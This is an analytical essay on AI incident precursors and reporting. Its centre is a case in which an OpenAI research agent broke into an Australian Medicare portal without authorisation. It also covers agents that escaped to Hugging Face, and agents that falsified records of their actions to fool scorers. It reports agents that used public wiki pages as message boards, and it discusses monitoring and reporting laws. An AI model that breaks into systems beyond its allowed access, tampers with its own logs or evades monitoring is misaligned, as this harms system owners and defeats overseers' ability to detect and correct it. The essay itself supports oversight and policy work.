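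In the Korea Times article, the economist Daron Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames companies for training models to score well on narrow measures, which encourages cheating, overconfidence and flattery. OpenAI's own finding that training had rewarded some of the probing supports this well. His view does not rule out an incubation period, because if he is right, fear of runaway superintelligence may be the decoy that draws attention away from ordinary defects in how companies train their models.

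### A disaster without a build-up

The next serious accident might come with little warning. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and draws on Perrow to explain how small failures could combine.

Rasmussen's picture of work drifting toward a fixed safety boundary also needs changing for AI, because the boundary can move toward a company even if the company's practice stays the same. If a company tests every model in the same sealed environment, a more capable model may escape when earlier ones could not. An experienced engineer watching for relaxed standards would see nothing wrong, and a long record of safe tests with weaker models would be little evidence that the next model is safe to test.

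Warnings may also become harder to read. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Agents had falsified about 7 per cent of the records in some places, though only on a small scale. When agents gave a reason, they said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but investigators rely on the same records. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, this was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

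### Harm without an event

Other harms might build up for years without producing a disaster in Turner's sense, because the damage would not be concentrated in time and space. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and reasonable, but together they gradually make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

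They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. No single moment attracts attention. An isolated person who uses an assistant may have turned to it because they were already isolated. And scoring one answer is much easier than measuring a change in someone's judgment over a year. They present this as something to investigate and do not claim that repeated use is harmful. They also note that studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness.

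If they are right about the danger, Turner's sequence would stop at its second stage, the incubation period. No precipitating event would expose the build-up, and no inquiry would follow to change people's beliefs. Road deaths are only a partial precedent, because the police count them, whereas nobody counts narrowed perspectives. Chin distinguishes two kinds of loss of control, and the companies typically assess their models only for the sudden kind, so their own tests are unlikely to fill the gap.

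Organizations that use AI may be building up hidden trouble as well. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies to AI a pattern that David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for opaque new technology. Such technology raises expectations and adds complications, which staff handle with workarounds. The workarounds hide the complications from everyone else, so the system appears to run smoothly until something happens that the workarounds can't handle, and people then blame human error. This could easily happen to programmers who rely on generated code, but Allspaw's examples are plausible hypotheticals rather than observed cases.

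### Evidence that would decide it

The companies' published policies are the easiest place to look. Barkett and colleagues propose coding each revision as stricter or looser and comparing the dates with safety incidents and competitors' moves. But rivals release models so often that almost any revision will fall within a few weeks of a launch. Researchers would need to compare the reasons companies gave, and have one group judge whether each revision was stricter or looser without knowing what had happened just before it.

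Incident counts would help if companies also reported how many runs they had searched. Anthropic's figure of six incidents in 141,006 runs is a useful start. If the rate fell as models became more capable, and the company searched just as hard, that would be evidence of learning. A rise in reported incidents would be ambiguous, because the companies only began to look seriously in July.

What companies do when nobody outside is watching matters even more. A log of every serious alert, including dismissed ones and the staff's reasons for dismissing them, would show whether people failed to understand the warnings, had grown used to them, or understood them and carried on. The companies' incident reports cannot show this because they start from the cases that went wrong.

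Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responders will pause runs for alerts that turn out to be harmless, and each pause will delay work that competitors are also doing. The rule could weaken over time, as some of NASA's post-Challenger reforms did. If, after a year of false alarms and with a rival in the lead, OpenAI's staff still have to show that an alert is false before letting a run continue, that would be good evidence that the company had learned from July.

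## How AI precursors could be noticed and reported in time

OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run after a severe alert helps only if an alert is raised. In June 2026 one of its agents broke into an Australian government website, and the company took weeks to notice. Little harm followed, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament trace this precursor from the breach to the government's response and show where the delays occurred.

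### The agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI trains models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which restates the company's account, one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model given this question was experimental, ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products and was never meant for release.

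Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from the tabled documents. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without a password, it got the server to run commands sent through the public page, and used this to read internal files and write a test file. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

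The company's email reached the agency 83 days later. (Accounts that pair the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email make it 84.)

| Stage | Began | Ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI's security team had it on record, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Interpreting and notifying | 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | at least 29 days |
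| Opening the email | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Confirming the weakness | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| Telling the Prime Minister's office | 15 September | about 19 September | about 4 days |
| Telling the public | about 19 September | 24 September | about 5 days |

### Detecting

Detection took up almost two-thirds of the 83 days. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, but it began to search them for cases like this only after the intrusion into Hugging Face in July, so the precursor came to light about a month after the accident it might have warned of. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI's later conclusion that models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" drove that intrusion. The agent in the Medicare portal seems to have done the same thing. If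 OpenAI had found the breach within two days, it would have had 17 days before 8 July, when its agents began the escape that ended at Hugging Face. It would have known that a model might break into someone else's server to answer a question, though not which vulnerability the agents would use.

Searching old records is slow and expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Watching runs as they happen is much faster. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry in October that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it was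 not meant to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes the one example he chose, a later breach that OpenAI reported to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

An alarm that also covered failed attempts would work even better. The agent failed at the Institute before it tried Medicare, so a monitor that stopped the run after that failure would have prevented the breach.

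Services Australia could also have noticed the breach. Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted the government's investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed it. A website's owner has a reason to look for breaches however diligent the AI developer is, but it sees only its own server.

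### Interpreting and notifying

By 12 August somebody at OpenAI knew what had happened. Part of the next four weeks was spent working out what sort of event it was. Kwon said that people were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to a Services Australia address for tips from the public. The agency's staff then spent four days, including a weekend, confirming that the vulnerability was real.

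Both sides handled the hole in the server competently. The email also mentioned the more unusual fact that an AI model had found the hole and used it unasked. Turner would probably have called the vulnerability a decoy. Asking whether a model had done something nobody had authorized could have helped both sides sort the report. When the answer is yes, a report should go to the people responsible for AI as well as those who repair servers.

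Kwon also said OpenAI delayed because it wanted more facts before speaking to those affected. The notice was still inaccurate. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

The server also stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about ten hours, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That is a minister's summary, but four weeks was too long even if the true figure is ten days.

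Developers could avoid choosing between speed and accuracy by sending a bare warning to the system's owner within hours, then following it with an account of the model's behaviour, with corrections. OpenAI told the inquiry that it now gives notice before it fully understands an incident. It had already apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

News of the breach also seems to have reached the top slowly. HeadTopics reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew by then. It would be worse if he did, but if he did not, this was another case of structural secrecy.

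### Acting

Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. A published contact point that is always staffed, and that must pass reports of AI behaviour to a named person in central government, would have saved most of that time.

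Once the right people knew, the authorities dealt with the weak server in days. By 29 September the government had told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Rules for this kind of event, however, will take at least half a year. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

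### Reporting duties in California, New York and Europe

Three laws require, or will require, developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required reports on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies deadlines for the European reports.

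| Law | Report to | Deadline after the developer learns of it | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if life is in imminent danger | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophe; some deception of the developer by a model |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Close to California's list |
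| EU AI Act and code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |

These lists mostly cover harm. California's clause on deception comes closest to covering near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified records of their actions, so that case comes closer to meeting the clause's conditions, although lawyers could dispute whether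 the risk had materially increased.

The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside all three laws. It injured nobody, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the portal had belonged to a European government, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that an unreleased research model was not covered by duties written mainly for models on the European market. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the organization whose system the model entered, though other laws on data breaches sometimes do.

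If all three had applied, the deadlines counted from 12 August would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August in Europe and 27 August in California, so the notice would have come 14 to 26 days sooner. None would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because each clock starts when the developer learns of the event. A developer that searches its records less therefore has less to report. California comes closest to requiring a search, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries would be unlikely to mention an agent reading statistics on skin medicines. A stronger rule would require developers to search, within a fixed number of days, every run that can reach the internet.

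Australia's plans come closer to addressing the case that prompted them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Another recommendation covers near misses, but would only encourage people to disclose them by protecting those who do. The length of the reporting period is still unclear, and Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

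### No-fault reports and independent investigators

Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. It would help when someone has seen a problem and has nobody safe or useful to tell. At OpenAI, a short report to an outside body might have helped the information get from the team that saw the agents' behaviour in May to the people who led the response in July. Such a system would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because nobody had noticed it.

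No-fault reporting conflicts with the demand for punishment. Australia is considering a criminal offence for companies whose models cause harm that the companies failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. If an employee's report could send a manager to prison, companies will be careful about what employees write down.

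Aviation manages the conflict by limiting which reports it protects. Australia's "Limited Use" rule for cyberattacks instead restricts what agencies may do with the information a company gives them, but leaves regulators free to build a case from other evidence. The review suggested similar protection for AI. This seems the better model for companies, since immunity for the conduct itself would let a careless developer escape prosecution by reporting quickly.

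Someone also has to work out what a report means. Barkett and colleagues point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of both the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The Australian review was neither independent nor published in full. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia, which the agent had broken into. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the report made clear that the country had "really good cybersecurity protections", but nobody outside government can check this. Other countries with similar portals still do not know why Australia's defences missed the agent.

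### Evaluators, thresholds and staged release

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see what incident reports leave out, including alerts that staff dismissed. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Australia's planned regulator could penalize a company that refuses independent checks of its models, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out. Placing evaluators inside companies mainly addresses structural secrecy, because they can carry information between teams and out of the company.

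A shortage of skilled people limits outside evaluation. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so outside bodies fall further behind every year. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where the qualified people in its plan were. Barkett and colleagues also want evaluators to have their own funding and access that does not depend on the company's cooperation. Otherwise, the company can withdraw that access.

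Thresholds fixed in advance address normalization, because people choose the limit before they have a launch to protect. A simple rule for agents could be that if one enters an outside system without permission, that run and every run with the same setup stop until someone explains what happened. The person who can lift a stop should have no stake in the schedule, unlike the manager who kept waiving NASA's launch constraint. Barkett and colleagues propose giving safety staff a power to halt releases that managers under pressure to ship could not override, and requiring written answers to safety objections.

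At the breach rate in Anthropic's tests, about one run in 23,500, such a threshold would stop work about 43 times a month at a company that made a million similar runs a month. The company would have a strong incentive to repair the setup, as intended, but an almost equally strong one to narrow the definition of a breach.

Justifying each stage of release addresses the false assurance that comes from earlier successes. Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat past deployments as precedent rather than proof, and to provide separate safety evidence for each more capable model. They also suggest that staff imagine a failure before deployment and work out which decisions could have led to it. To cover a case like the Medicare agent, the stages would have to begin with the first training run in which a model might reach the internet. Without knowing about any particular server, someone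 could have asked in May what a model would do if the published statistics did not contain its answer.

### Counting anomalies per run

A company may report more incidents because its agents are behaving worse, because it is running more of them or because it is looking harder. Separating these takes three numbers, namely the incidents found, the number of runs and the share of incidents that the search catches. A company can estimate the last by planting records of known misbehaviour among its logs and counting how many its monitors flag. Then:

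estimated rate = incidents found ÷ (runs × share of planted cases caught)

The figures below are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents found | 20 | 120 |
| Planted cases caught | 40% | 80% |
| Estimated incidents | 50 | 150 |
| Estimated rate per million runs | 50 | 37.5 |

Reported incidents rose sixfold, but the estimated rate fell by a quarter. The public still faced three times as many incidents, so a regulator would need both the rate and the total. The fall in the rate is also uncertain, because only 20 incidents were found in the first year. Allowing for chance alone, that year's rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 77 per million, which overlaps with the second year's range of about 31 to 45.

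The same reasoning applies when a company finds nothing. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like OpenAI's involving Australian government sites. If the true rate is *r* and a company searches *N* runs, the chance of finding none is about e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is 3. Finding none in 200 million runs would therefore make a rate above about 1 in 67 million unlikely. But if the search catches only one incident in ten, that limit rises to about 1 in 6.7 million. How reassuring the statement is therefore depends on how good the search was. Planted cases would help measure this, but they would overstate it somewhat, because people can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have already thought of.

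### What governments could tell each other

Each organization that OpenAI notified learned about its own website, and only OpenAI could see the pattern across organizations. MeriTalk cites press reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. OpenAI generally withholds names, but it has published the kinds of activity it found. Agents got past access controls, used exposed login details, inserted commands into public forms, and used public wiki pages as message boards.

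Governments could share this kind of information during a slow build-up without naming a victim. They would need to know what the agents did, on what sort of task, how often, and what stopped them. A health ministry in another country could then check whether its own statistics portal accepts commands from strangers.

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Officials use an emergency channel only when they think something is alarming enough to justify it. Most precursors do not look alarming. Albanese, for example, called the Medicare breach minor. Governments can also pass on only what developers have told them, and Australia knew nothing for 83 days. Rivals have a further reason to withhold reports, because a candid account of a near miss reveals how capable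 an unreleased model is and which government websites are weak.

Nuclear regulators use separate channels for accidents and for precursors. A convention adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl accident requires states to give prompt notice of accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border. The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse would not have required such notice. Regulators share reports of faults like that through a restricted system, which the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The planned dialogue between the United States and China could play a similar role if each side brought counts of anomalies to every meeting, since nobody would then have to decide whether a particular event was worth a call.

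### False alarms, secrecy and gaming

A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than recipients can read. Research agents probably fail to get past access controls very often, and Services Australia took a day and a half to open one email. A workable rule might require individual reports of successful intrusions, but only counts of failed ones and a random sample of them for someone to read. Regulators would miss some warnings under this rule, but they would miss more if nobody had time to open the reports.

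Secrecy is justified while a weakness remains open, because publishing it would help attackers. Once the owner has repaired the server, that reason no longer applies, so confidential reports could become public after a fixed period unless someone justifies an extension. Avoiding embarrassment is a poorer reason for secrecy. The tabled messages show Australian officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

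Companies can also game the measures by logging an event as a vulnerability rather than misbehaviour, or by splitting one long run into ten short ones to lower the rate per run. Hours of agent activity would be harder to manipulate than a count of runs, and evaluators with access to the raw logs could check the labels. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory disclosure because a requirement would set "clear expectations". Companies that have had to invent their own standard may well want such clarity, but the details of the rules will determine how much they have to disclose.

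The hardest objection is that a warning may reach people who cannot act on it. Barkett and colleagues note that companies may document what their testers find without giving the testers any authority to change the outcome. HeadTopics reports that Australia's federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The powers ministers described for the new regulator in November were penalties and independent checks. If the legislation grants no others, a regulator that correctly identifies a precursor will be able to punish the company afterwards but not halt the next training run.
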